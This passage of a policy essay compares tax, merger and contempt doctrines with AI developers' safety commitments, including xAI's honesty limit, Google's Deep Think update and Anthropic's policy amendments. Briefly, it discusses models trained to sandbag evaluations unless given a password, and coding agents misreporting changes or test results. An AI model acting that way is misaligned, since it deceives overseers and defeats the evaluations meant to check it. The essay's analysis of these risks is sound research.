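| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | Several key employees | $2.4 billion |
| Nvidia and Groq, December 2025 | Chief executive, president and core engineers | $20 billion |

American officials have grown more suspicious of these deals. The FTC opened an investigation of Microsoft and Inflection in 2024 but had published no findings by May 2026. In January 2026 its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said the agency was looking closely at such deals and might issue guidance, according to the law firm Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (2026). In March the FTC's top antitrust official said the deals appear designed solely to avoid merger reporting (Koenig, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*, 2026). In June Ferguson told MLex (2026) that the agency had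 become better at spotting the deals before they closed. It was still studying whether its existing powers were sufficient.

The FTC's premerger office has long held that a nonexclusive license is not an asset under the HSR rules, and hiring people does not require a filing either. If a deal is in substance hiring plus a nonexclusive license, looking past its form changes nothing. For this reason, HSF Kramer argues that the avoidance rule does not normally cover such deals. It also notes that Groq kept operating and could license its technology to others. Fridman would instead treat a start-up's know-how and business information as assets that the larger company has acquired.

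In a letter to Nvidia, US senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal made the more practical objection that a license to Groq's technology is worth less to other companies once the engineers who would have improved it have left. Later licenses would help settle this. If no other company wants one, Nvidia's license may be exclusive in practice. HSF Kramer accepts that a license can be exclusive in practice, for example when the company that granted it then dissolves.

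The British authority had an easier task because the word "enterprise" in its statute could include a team. Even a rule that looks to substance needs a category that covers that substance. If a safety framework covers "models", a developer's new mode, tool or service must fall within that term for the framework to apply.

### A coding model and a limit on lying

xAI's safety framework of August 2025 contained an unusually clear limit. The company would not deploy a model that lied more than 50 percent of the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for writing software, with a score of 71.9 percent. According to Gallagher, xAI's justification was that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding.

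This could be a reasonable explanation. A benchmark of false statements may reveal little about a tool that edits code, since a programmer can run the code to see whether it works. But Gallagher replies that the risk of losing control over a model is arguably greater when it acts on a computer than when it only chats. A coding agent that misreports what it changed, or whether its tests passed, could cause the kind of problem an honesty limit is meant to prevent.

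The label "coding model" would deserve weight if the model had the usual features of a narrow tool. An assessor could check whether customers could use it for other work, and how many did. The assessor could also test how often the model misreported its own coding work, to see whether the MASK result mattered in practice. The assessor should also check whether the framework, as it stood on the day of release, made an exception for specialized models. If it did not, xAI broke the limit, and evidence that the model was harmless could only make the breach less serious. SB 53 was not yet in force, so any breach was of a voluntary promise.

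### Google's Deep Think update

On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework promises new safety evaluations when a model update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". A spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later said that Google had run additional evaluations and that these confirmed the launch was safe.

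A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, Google's equivalent of a system card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this model, and that the public had used it for seven days before it was announced.

Google's account is possible, because a reasoning mode can give the same model more time and computing power for each answer, which can raise its score without new training. The two scores also compare a special mode with an ordinary model, so they exaggerate the effect of the update. The timing of Gemini 3.1 Pro's release is suggestive but does not prove which model was running on February 12.

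Google's internal records could settle that point. They should show exactly which model weights Deep Think used each day and when the company finished training Gemini 3.1 Pro. The dates and results of the additional evaluations matter even more. If Google completed suitable tests before the launch, it may have kept the substance of its promise even if its first answer was wrong.

If Google did not run new tests, saying that this was the same model is only a partial defense. Google could argue that extra computing power is not a "model update". But the framework calls for new tests because a stronger product may be more dangerous, and users get the stronger product whether the improvement comes from new weights or from longer reasoning. Given that purpose, the old evaluations would be enough only if they had tested the model at a similar level of performance.

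### Routes around the AI Act

Companies can make similar arguments about a statute. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) examines how companies might respond to the EU's AI Act with "avoision", conduct that follows the letter of a law but goes against its intent and saves the company money. It sorts the possible strategies into three tiers.

| Tier | What the company argues | Example |
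|---|---|---|
| Scope | The act does not apply at all | A person passes on an AI system's advice, and the company says that the person made the decision |
| Exemptions | An exception covers the product | A company calls its model open source but withholds documentation that others need to use it |
| Categories | The product belongs in a class with lighter duties | A company sells an education product as a general-purpose model, although the act treats education as a high-risk use |

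The categories tier matters most to frontier developers, because the act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply only to those with "systemic risk". A developer could try to avoid that label by picking benchmarks on which its model looks weak. It could also train the model to underperform in tests unless the prompt contains a password, which other researchers have shown to be possible. Yew and colleagues compare this to the devices that Volkswagen installed to reduce its cars' emissions during testing.

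Most of these strategies were predictions, since the act was new and there was little evidence of how companies were responding. Many of the strategies also have ordinary uses. For example, a hospital may want a doctor to review an AI system's advice to catch mistakes. An assessor could check how often the doctor rejects the advice and how long each review takes. If the doctor approves nearly everything within seconds, the decision is probably human in name only. Yew and colleagues recommend that lawmakers clarify the act's definitions and consider requiring independent risk assessments.

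### Counting compute

Whether a model crosses a computing threshold depends on what the developer counts. Suppose a company uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train a large "teacher" model and another 2 × 10^25 to train a smaller "student" on the teacher's answers (distillation). The two training runs together exceed the threshold of 10^26 operations in California's SB 53, but neither does so alone. The law counts later fine-tuning toward a model's total, but its definition does not expressly mention a separate teacher.

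Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, give an example of selective counting. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for its V3 model. That figure left out the cost of the stronger model V3 had learned from. They also criticize counting rules from an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, that would leave out abandoned branches of a project and repeated computations.

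Casper and colleagues propose seven principles for a better count:

1. Count all the computing power and technical costs of a project, including teacher models, data preparation and failed attempts.
2. Leave out open resources that the developer got free from others, but consider counting those it recently released itself.
3. Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, so that safety testing does not push a model over the threshold.
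4. Allow reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable.
5. Require an itemized report that an auditor can check.
6. Set separate thresholds for cost and computing power, because a developer can reduce one by increasing the other.
7. Update the thresholds and the counting rules regularly.

The exclusion for safety work could become a loophole, since much research makes models both safer and more capable. To address this, the proposal requires developers to justify each exclusion in the itemized report. Some cases would remain unclear, such as basic research that later helps several models.

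A low operation count often has an innocent explanation. Developers use distillation whether or not a law applies, because small models are cheaper to run. Deliberately stopping at 9 × 10^25 operations is lawful planning, like pricing a merger just below the filing threshold, even if the model turns out to be capable. The EU's power to designate smaller models partly addresses this problem.

An assessor can still question what belongs in the count. They could check the computing cluster's logs to see what the company ran, and planning documents to see whether it treated teacher and student as one project. They could also ask whether the company had planned the smaller model before the threshold became law, and whether it gave investors a larger computing total than it gave the regulator.

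## Joining up the steps: split arrangements and rules changed before a release

A developer can escape a promise through a series of individually permitted steps. It might loosen its safety framework one week and, the next week, release a model that the old wording would have held back. Frameworks allow amendments, and the model complies with the framework in force on the day of release. Each step in *Gregory* was also lawful on its own. US tax courts can use the step transaction doctrine to join separate steps that add up to something a rule was meant to catch.

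### Three tests for joining steps

Courts use three tests, and a sequence usually has to meet only one of them.

| Test | Courts join the steps if | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Binding commitment | The taxpayer was legally bound to take the later steps when it took the first | A taxpayer can defeat the test by leaving the last step optional |
| End result | The taxpayer planned the steps from the start as parts of one transaction with a particular outcome | The test depends on proof of intention |
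| Mutual interdependence | The earlier steps would have been pointless without the later ones | An early step often has some small use of its own |

Two disputes about McDonald's show that whether courts treat separate steps as one transaction can depend on intention. In the 1970s the company bought out some of its franchise owners with its own shares, and two groups of owners sold nearly all of those shares within months. A purchase with shares could count as a tax-free reorganization only if the owners kept a stake in the company. In 1982 an appeals court treated the purchase and the later sale as one transaction for one group, which had wanted cash from the start. In 1987 the Tax Court refused to do so for the other group because it found that those owners had meant to keep their shares and later changed their minds.

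When a court joins steps, it changes the facts to which it applies the rule. It can combine the steps a taxpayer took, but it generally can't invent others.

### Liberty Global and Project Soy

The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided the tax case *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America* on April 21, 2026. The case shows how much depends on whether a court looks at a whole series of steps or at each step separately. Liberty Global, an American telecommunications company with a British parent, controlled Telenet, a Belgian telecommunications company. It planned to sell its interest in Telenet to the parent at a gain of $2.4 billion.

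After a 2017 tax reform, an American company that sold a foreign company could treat its gain as a dividend, up to the amount of the foreign company's earnings, and deduct that dividend. Congress meant the deduction for earnings that were exempt from a new annual tax on foreign profits. But the reform left a gap, because the annual tax fell only on Americans who still held shares on the last day of the foreign company's tax year. If Liberty Global created earnings inside Telenet and sold the company a few days before Telenet's tax year ended, those earnings would escape the annual tax and still support the deduction.

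Liberty Global's advisers called the plan Project Soy and took it through 16 versions. The company carried out the last one within four days in December 2018:

1. Telenet's operating company reduced the recorded value of its shares, which gave its holding company a claim on it for billions of dollars.
2. The holding company bought a financing subsidiary from the operating company for $4.
3. The operating company changed its legal form, so that American tax law treated it as a separate corporation and no longer as part of its owner. Debts between the two, which tax law had ignored until then, suddenly counted.
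4. A Liberty Global affiliate sold the holding company to the British parent in exchange for a $3.2 billion note.

The first three steps produced $4.8 billion of earnings on paper. Liberty Global then treated its whole $2.4 billion gain from the fourth step as a dividend and deducted it. The Treasury had meanwhile issued a regulation to close the gap. The company followed it at first, then filed an amended return and sued for a refund of nearly $110 million. A trial judge struck down the regulation because the Treasury had not given the public a chance to comment, but denied the refund under the economic substance doctrine.

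Liberty Global admitted that its first three steps did not meaningfully change its economic position and had no substantial purpose apart from tax. It argued only that the doctrine was not "relevant", a word Congress used when it wrote the doctrine into statute in 2010. Each step was an ordinary business choice, such as organizing a corporation or deciding how to finance it, and the company said such choices were exempt.

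The appeals court rejected this by two votes to one. It held that Project Soy had to be judged as a whole, because the statute defines a transaction to include "a series of transactions". Liberty Global had conceded that it would probably not have taken the first three steps if it had not been planning the fourth. The majority feared that otherwise any taxpayer could protect a complex scheme by including a few ordinary transactions in it. The court left open whether an ordinary transaction on its own would be exempt.

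The court did not rule on the step transaction doctrine, which the government had raised as an alternative argument, but Liberty Global's concession comes close to meeting the mutual interdependence test. The result also shows that a court can join steps without undoing all of them. The trial judge, whose decision the appeals court upheld, taxed the sale, which was real, and disregarded the three steps that had only created earnings.

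### The dissent and the split with the Tax Court

Judge Allison Eid dissented, arguing that "relevant" must mean something, so a court has to decide whether the doctrine applies before it asks whether a transaction has economic substance. In her view, it applies only where the tax provision itself depends on economic reality or motive, as words like "loss" and "indebtedness" do. She therefore examined Project Soy step by step. Tax law lets owners choose when to sell, even purely to save tax, and lets companies choose their tax status. Eid also pointed out that the government would have taxed the earnings as real if the sale had come on the last day of the year, so it could hardly call them artificial because the sale came on December 28. Congress had made a drafting error, and she thought judges should not correct it.

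The Tax Court had taken a similar view of the word "relevant" in *Patel v. Commissioner* (2025). It held that the statute requires a separate decision on relevance, and it made that decision by looking at how earlier courts had used the doctrine. The taxpayers in *Patel* lost too, so the conflict is about method. The law firm Davis Polk's *Divided 10th Circuit Affirms District Court Economic Substance Doctrine* notes this tension and criticizes the Tenth Circuit for giving little guidance. The Tenth Circuit declined to rehear the case on August 17, 2026 (*Liberty Global v. United States*, 2026). Three of its 12 judges voted to rehear it, and Eid wrote for them that the majority's approach leaves too much to courts and the government.

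The court does not appear to have imposed a penalty, although the law firm Proskauer's *In Liberty Global, the Tenth Circuit Leaves Taxpayers with an Opinion* reports one of 40 percent. Neither the opinion nor the August order mentions a penalty, and the suit was about a refund. Jack Townsend's *Liberty Global's Tax Scam Fails in Tenth Circuit* (2026), which strongly supports the majority, treats the penalty as an issue still to come.

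### An amendment followed by a release

An assessor could apply the three tests to a developer that loosens a safeguard and releases a model ten days later. The binding commitment test would seldom help, because a developer can usually postpone a release, but it might matter if the developer had already promised the model to a large customer by a fixed date. Under the end result test, the assessor would ask whether the developer amended the safeguard to release the model. Release schedules and drafts of the amendment would be the best evidence. Under the mutual interdependence test, the assessor would ask whether the developer would still have made the amendment if it had canceled the release.

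If the steps belong together, the assessor judges the release by the framework's old text. The assessor would find that the framework did not constrain this release, because the developer removed the constraint when it was about to matter. This does not make the release illegal, because a developer, unlike a taxpayer, may rewrite the rule it has to follow.

Developers could also split an upgrade into small updates, each too minor to trigger new tests. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) guarded against this by requiring full testing once a model was "notably more capable" than the last fully tested model, so small improvements added up. Six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar work also triggered the tests, however small each change. A rule that compared each update only with the one before would have been much easier to evade.

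### How Anthropic's policy has changed

Anthropic's voluntary policy has the longest public record of amendments. Anthropic (2026) lists every version with its date and explains most of the changes in changelogs.

| Version and date | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 19, 2023 | First version |
| 2.0, October 15, 2024 | Added a threshold for models that speed up AI research; turned the threshold for models that can replicate themselves into a checkpoint for more testing; lengthened the interval between full tests from three months to six |
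| 2.1, March 31, 2025 | Added a threshold for help to state weapons programs; recorded that Anthropic would no longer promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2, May 14, 2025 | Narrowed the required protection against insiders |
| 3.0, February 24, 2026 | Dropped the commitment to pause; added public goals and regular risk reports |
| 3.1, April 2, 2026 | Clarified the AI research threshold and stated that Anthropic remains free to pause |
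| 3.2, April 29, 2026 | Let the company's trust request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3, May 26, 2026 | Revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |

Some of these changes tightened the policy and others loosened it, as one would expect from a company that was learning. For example, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and then doubled the three-month testing interval. It explained that the shorter interval had pushed its teams to test often when they could have tested better. Anthropic admitted the breach under the old rule before it relied on the new one, so the amendment did not hide it, even if a skeptic could say that the company missed a deadline and then moved it.

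### The amendment of May 2025

Under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), one of Anthropic's levels of protection, the company had to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal its model weights, by attackers including criminal groups, terrorists and its own employees. Until May 14, 2025, the only insiders the policy expressly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 of the policy excluded everyone working for a foreign state and all "sophisticated" insiders, which it defined as people who had access to systems that process model weights or could request it. The company still had to guard against other employees. Anthropic described the change as minor.

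Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3, as a precaution. According to a copy of its announcement on Longterm Wiki, Anthropic had not established that the model could give serious help to people trying to build chemical or biological weapons, but it could no longer rule this out. No released model had yet been subject to the security standard when Anthropic narrowed it.

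Read literally, the old text required Anthropic to protect against a trusted engineer who decided to steal the weights, unless that engineer was a highly sophisticated agent of a foreign state. If Anthropic could not do this, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversaw the policy, could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance. If those failed too, the policy called for stronger restrictions, which for a security failure meant deleting the weights. Anthropic also had to pause training any model at least as capable until the security standard was in place.

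It is uncertain whether Opus 4 would have failed the old rule. Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who advised on the policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that staff disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some believed that even skilled employees with authorized access should be unable to steal the weights, which Karnofsky calls an unrealistic goal in the time the company had. Others thought sophisticated insiders had never been part of the goal, and Karnofsky thinks Anthropic probably met this lower standard. The old footnote favors the stricter reading, because excluding only one rare kind of insider would have had little point if the standard already left out the rest.

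Anthropic justified the change by saying that the weapons threat behind ASL-3 involved large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model, and so did not call for protection against these insiders. An assessor would want to see how the company had ruled out a single employee leaking the weights, which could also give many people access to an unguarded model.

Critics at the time were more concerned about Anthropic's 2023 commitment to define ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model. *Anthropic Is Quietly Backpedalling on Its Safety Commitments* argued that the company may have abandoned this commitment by releasing Opus 4. The March 2025 changelog had recorded the end of the commitment seven weeks before the release. Anthropic had by then described the abilities that would call for ASL-4 and said it had ruled them out for Opus 4. But it had not worked out the ASL-4 safeguards, and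 version 2.2 left them to a future update.

### What version 3.0 removed

In version 2.2, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 removed that language. As GovAI explain, Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections but stopped committing to the stronger security it had planned for later models to protect their weights from theft by states. Anthropic now recommends that security for the whole industry. It also promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals that it does not treat as binding.

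Anthropic also removed a threshold that its models were close to reaching. Under the old policy, a model that could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic required ASL-3 security and a written argument that the company had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but that ruling it out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy kept only a higher threshold, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

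The old requirement at the lower threshold was fairly modest. Anthropic already had the required security in place and had just published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. A model that crossed the threshold would have forced a pause only if the company could not make the required written argument. The higher thresholds were the main difficulty because they called for security against states.

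The old policy also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer reached a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to act. Under version 3.0 Anthropic can go ahead without claiming that there is such a rival, but it must explain in its risk reports why it thinks the benefits justify the risks.

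### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) presents the change as the answer to a collective action problem, because the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one developer paused while the others continued, the least careful would determine how fast development went, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

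In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three more specific reasons. First, its thresholds had proved ambiguous. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not show that the risk was low, but longer laboratory studies had not shown that it was high. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation, which Anthropic had hoped its thresholds would encourage. Third, a single company might be unable to put the highest safeguards in place. The announcement cites a report by RAND, a research organization, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

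Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had argued for it for about a year. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve the required security in that time without a pause, possibly lasting years, or something close to one. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have been extremely damaging to the company. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, and similar pressure to find that safeguards were on track. Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result, but argues that honest assessment becomes easier when an unwelcome finding has less severe consequences. Karnofsky also warns that staff who think a rule unreasonable may try to satisfy its letter and ignore its spirit.

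This evidence is valuable partly because it is awkward for Anthropic. Because of it, an assessor should recheck the findings made under the old policy, including the judgment that Opus 4.6 had not reached the research threshold.

### The case that Anthropic broke a promise

Critics answer that a promise to pause matters only if the company keeps it when pausing is hard. The 2023 policy said that following it "implies that we commit to pause" if safeguards fell behind. Some critics say that Anthropic employees had described the policy to them as binding, and that people chose careers partly on that basis. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz asks how far the company broke its promises and how much it had benefited from people relying on them.

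Anthropic's defenders can point to the text, which always allowed revisions and contained the escape clause. Karnofsky says he has seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. But he accepts that people could easily think Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that the company was responsible for that impression. GovAI similarly says Anthropic let the commitment look firmer than it was and did not correct the impression. Anthropic had the right to change the policy, but people who relied on its public image still have a fair complaint.

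In a second post, Mowshowitz writes that "nothing in RSP v3 is a commitment". This goes too far, because Anthropic still undertakes to maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do. Mowshowitz also argues that if Anthropic can't trust itself to measure abilities that might trigger a pause, its experiment in voluntary self-regulation has failed. This objection is harder to answer. Removing the penalty for an honest finding may make findings more honest, but it also means they have fewer consequences.

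Critics and defenders also disagree about whether to judge version 3.0 as a package. GovAI came to view it more favorably after weighing the new risk reports and roadmap against the lost commitment. A critic could reply, as the majority did in *Liberty Global*, that harmless parts should not protect the rest. They might add that Anthropic could have introduced the reports while keeping the pause. Karnofsky answers that the parts depend on each other, because staff can't work toward an achievable roadmap while the policy directs them to aim for safeguards that the company doesn't expect to reach. This argument is reasonable for the roadmap but weaker for the risk reports, which a company could publish under either policy.

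### Telling learning from avoidance

Four questions help to separate an amendment that corrects a mistake from one that clears the way for a release.

| Question | Suggests learning | Suggests avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| When did the developer make the change? | Long before any model was affected | Just before a model would have triggered the old rule |
| What notice did it give? | It published the old and new texts before the change took effect | Outsiders found out after the release |
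| What reason did it give? | New evidence that the old rule was mistaken, which outsiders can check | A general appeal to flexibility, or no reason |
| Would the next release have failed the old rule? | No, or only on a technical point | Yes, on a safeguard that mattered |

The last question deserves the most weight, because an amendment can't have been necessary for the next model's release if that model would have passed under the old rules, however suspicious the timing. The other three questions matter most when the model would have failed.

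On these questions, Anthropic's amendment of May 2025 looks more like avoidance than the company suggested by calling it minor. It came eight days before the standard first applied, and Opus 4 probably did not meet the old text, read literally. In Anthropic's favor, it published the change and a reason for it before the release, which is more than OpenAI did when it relied on an unwritten condition for GPT-5.3-Codex. There is no public evidence that Anthropic made the amendment in order to release Opus 4. An assessor would need the company's internal messages from that spring to decide whether it did, but the public facts are enough to justify asking for them.

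Version 3.0 was a much larger change, but it fits the step transaction doctrine less well. Anthropic said publicly that it did not expect to be able to keep the old commitments, and nothing published ties the rewrite to a particular release. Karnofsky's year of advocacy also makes the two weeks after the February 10 statement look less suspicious. The change was closer to repealing a rule than to avoiding one. But Anthropic published the new policy on the day it took effect, so outsiders had no time to object.

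Developers could avoid many of these disputes by adopting a transition rule under which a loosened safeguard would not apply to any model that had already entered its final safety tests when the developer published the change. The rule could allow an exception if an independent reviewer agreed that the original safeguard was mistaken. SB 53 has no such rule, and its 30-day deadline for publishing changes would let a company amend its framework, release the model and explain the change afterward.

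## Testing effect and purpose: did the commitment change anything?

Once the assessor knows which text binds the developer, what it covers and which steps belong together, the next question is whether the commitment changed what the developer did. US tax law has the most explicit test of this kind. In 2010 Congress wrote the economic substance doctrine into section 7701(o) of the tax code, which the law firm Nelson Mullins quotes. A transaction has economic substance only if it meets two conditions:

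1. Apart from federal income tax, it changes the taxpayer's economic position in a meaningful way.
2. Apart from federal income tax, the taxpayer has a substantial purpose for entering into it.

A transaction that fails either condition loses its tax benefits. Before 2010, some courts required taxpayers to meet only one. That made schemes easier to defend, since an adviser could add a small genuine investment to show an effect, or a memo about business strategy to show a purpose.

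The statute also requires a taxpayer who relies on the chance of profit to show that the expected profit before tax is substantial compared with the expected tax saving, both in present value. If a scheme were likely to earn $10,000 and save $1 million in tax, its profit would be too small to meet this standard.

The doctrine makes the law less predictable. The Senate Finance Committee's *Economic Substance Doctrine* explains that the tax code's detailed rules let taxpayers work out what they owe and plan accordingly, but courts can still deny tax benefits to a transaction that meets the literal requirements.

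### An annuity that lost money before tax

In December 1953, Karl Knetsch bought ten annuity bonds from the Sam Houston Life Insurance Company for $4,004,000, according to Justice Brennan's opinion in *Knetsch v. United States* (1960). He paid $4,000 in cash and borrowed the rest from the insurer at 3.5 percent interest, while the bonds grew at only 2.5 percent. In the first year he paid $140,000 in interest to hold bonds that would gain about $100,000. The loan was nonrecourse, so if he stopped paying, the insurer could take back the bonds but nothing else he owned.

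Five days after the purchase, Knetsch borrowed $99,000 against growth the bonds had not yet earned. He did much the same a year later.

| | 1953 | 1954 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash toward the price | $4,000 | – | $4,000 |
| Interest paid | $143,465 | $147,105 | $290,570 |
| Borrowed back from the insurer | $99,000 | $104,000 | $203,000 |
| Net cost | $48,465 | $43,105 | $91,570 |

Knetsch and his wife deducted all the interest, which would have cut their taxes for the two years by $233,297.68. They lost $91,570 without the deduction but would have come out about $142,000 ahead with it. In theory, the bonds would have paid Knetsch $90,171 a month from the age of 90. But he kept borrowing against them, and if he had continued, only $1,000 would have been left by then, enough to pay him $43 a month.

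The Supreme Court ruled there had been no real debt, so the payments were not interest. The trial judge had found that Knetsch's only motive was the deduction, but the Court did not rely on that finding and looked instead at what the deal had done for him. It found "nothing of substance to be realized" beyond the deduction. The $91,570 was the insurer's fee for making the arrangement look like a loan.

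Justice Douglas and two colleagues dissented, pointing out that people often borrow at 5 or 6 percent to buy securities that pay very little, and that some of them also want only the deduction. The insurer was a real company selling policies that Texas law allowed. Congress had already ended the deduction for annuities bought after March 1, 1954, and Douglas thought the courts should leave such problems to Congress.

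### Odd arrangements that survived

The Court accepted another strange-looking deal in *Frank Lyon Co. v. United States* (1978). A bank in Little Rock, Arkansas, wanted a new headquarters, but banking rules prevented it from financing the building in the usual way. Frank Lyon Company, a home furnishings distributor, bought the building and leased it back to the bank. Lyon put in $500,000 of its own money and borrowed $7.14 million from an insurance company. For the first 25 years, the bank's rent equaled Lyon's mortgage payments. The bank could also buy the building back for the remaining mortgage plus Lyon's $500,000 with 6 percent interest. The government argued that Lyon had simply lent the bank $500,000 and could not claim an owner's deductions.

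The Court sided with Lyon by seven votes to two. Regulation had given the parties a non-tax reason for the structure. Lyon was also personally liable for the mortgage, whereas Knetsch could have defaulted on his loan without being personally liable. If the bank had stopped paying rent, Lyon would still have owed the insurance company millions of dollars.

A federal appeals court refused to look past the form in *Summa Holdings v. Commissioner* (2017). The case involved two tax breaks that Congress had created separately. One was a type of export company that pays no corporate income tax and does not have to do any business. The other was the Roth retirement account, where investments grow tax-free but savers can contribute only a few thousand dollars a year. Two brothers' Roth accounts acquired one of these export companies for a small sum. The family's manufacturing group then paid the company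 more than $5 million in commissions over several years, which reached the accounts as dividends.

The tax authority treated the payments as dividends to the group's shareholders, followed by contributions far above the legal limit. The appeals court disagreed, saying that Congress had designed these export companies to be "all form and no substance", so their lack of substance was no reason to ignore them. The family had used two tax breaks as written, and if the combination was too generous, Congress could change it.

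AI rules contain similar built-in choices. When a developer skips outside evaluation under the EU Code of Practice's exception for similar models, an assessor can check whether the models are similar, but shouldn't object merely because the exception saved the developer time. SB 53 likewise lets a developer amend its framework. Under the reasoning in *Summa*, amending it openly doesn't breach the act, even if the amendment removes the only part that constrained the developer.

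### Apple's 27 percent commission

Courts face a similar problem when a company obeys the words of an order but carries on much as before. Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued Apple in 2020 over its App Store. Apple took a commission of up to 30 percent on purchases inside apps and barred developers from directing customers to cheaper ways to pay. In 2021 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ordered Apple to stop prohibiting links to outside payment pages. The order took effect in January 2024 and did not mention commissions.

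Apple then allowed the links but charged a 27 percent commission on purchases customers made within seven days of following one. On a $10 purchase inside an app, a developer paid Apple $3. On a $10 linked purchase, it paid Apple $2.70, plus typically about 30 cents to another company to process the payment. Apple estimated internally that developers' outside costs would exceed the 3 percentage points they saved on commission. Apple also limited the design of the links and showed a full-screen warning to customers who tapped one. By May 2024, only 34 of about 136,000 developers had applied to use the links.

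Gonzalez Rogers found Apple in civil contempt on April 30, 2025, relying heavily on documents Apple's executives wrote while making the decision. Phil Schiller, who oversaw the App Store, had argued for complying with the order, but the chief executive, Tim Cook, sided with the finance team. A finance executive testified that Apple had not known what fee it would charge until January 2024, but the documents showed that it had settled on 27 percent in July 2023. The judge concluded that Apple "at every turn chose the most anticompetitive option" and banned it from charging any commission on linked purchases.

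Within about a week of the new order, Spotify and Amazon's Kindle app added links that they had not offered during the previous 15 months. This gives a rough measure of how much Apple's terms had discouraged links that the companies clearly wanted to use. The order removed the warning screens and design limits as well as the commission, so the commission may not have been the only obstacle.

Apple appealed, and on December 11, 2025, Judge Smith's opinion in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple Inc* (2025) affirmed the sanctions in part and reversed them in part. Bloomberg Government's *Apple Loses Appeals Court Ruling in App Store Fight With Epic* (2025) reports that the appeals court agreed the 27 percent fee violated the order and upheld the contempt finding, but told Gonzalez Rogers to reconsider what Apple could charge. The law firm Perkins Coie says the court limited the commission to costs that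 are "genuinely and reasonably necessary" to coordinate linked purchases.

On June 30, 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case in the term that began in October (Constantin, 2026, *Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal over App Store contempt finding*). The Court limited its review to one legal question (iClarified, 2026, *Supreme Court to Hear Apple's Appeal of App Store Contempt Ruling*). Apple (2026) said in its petition that appeals courts disagree about the standard for civil contempt. It mainly argues that a company should not be punished for violating the "spirit" of an order (Law360, *Apple Urges High Court To Nix App Store Contempt Order*). Thirty-two states, the District of Columbia and companies including Spotify and Microsoft have backed Epic (Levytam, 2026, *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal*).

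Apple can reasonably argue that it lacked fair warning, since the 2021 order could have mentioned fees and didn't. Epic can answer that a fee that cancels the whole benefit of a link works much like a ban on links. If Apple wins, judges will probably have to write such orders in more detail. An AI watchdog that only publishes its findings would be less affected, because it can report that a promise changed nothing without punishing anyone.

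### Estimating the effect of a safety commitment

An assessor who estimates what an AI developer would have done without a commitment may find that the commitment explains only part of a change in the developer's behavior. Suppose a company planned to release a model on March 1. Its safety framework committed it to tests that lasted until March 22, but delays at a data center would have pushed the release to March 15 anyway. The commitment therefore delayed the model by one week, although the company could truthfully announce that it had spent three extra weeks on safety testing.

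Each kind of evidence needs its own comparison, and each has other possible explanations.

| What the developer did | What to compare it with | What else might explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed a model | The schedule approved before the commitment applied | Late chips or a failed training run |
| Withheld a model | Whether rivals sold similar models, and the revenue the developer expected | High running costs or weak demand |
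| Added a safeguard | The developer's earlier models, and rivals with no such commitment | Large customers asked for it |
| Spent money or moved staff | The previous budget and hiring plan | The whole company was growing |

Rival companies are an imperfect comparison because they watch each other. If one company adopts a safeguard because of its framework and two others copy it, comparing the three would suggest that the framework had no effect, even though it changed what all three did.

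The tax rule about size also applies to safety commitments. A company may gain trust, customers and lighter regulation from a commitment. If all it does in return is hold one extra meeting before each release, its conduct has technically changed, but too little to matter much.

### What purpose adds

Evidence of purpose should come mainly from what the decision-makers wrote at the time. Apple's internal messages were more useful than its later testimony because the people who wrote them were trying to make a decision, not persuade a judge. The equivalent at an AI developer would be release memos, messages between safety staff and executives, and drafts of the framework. Staff may learn to write these documents with a future assessor in mind, so a candid early draft is usually better evidence than the final memo.

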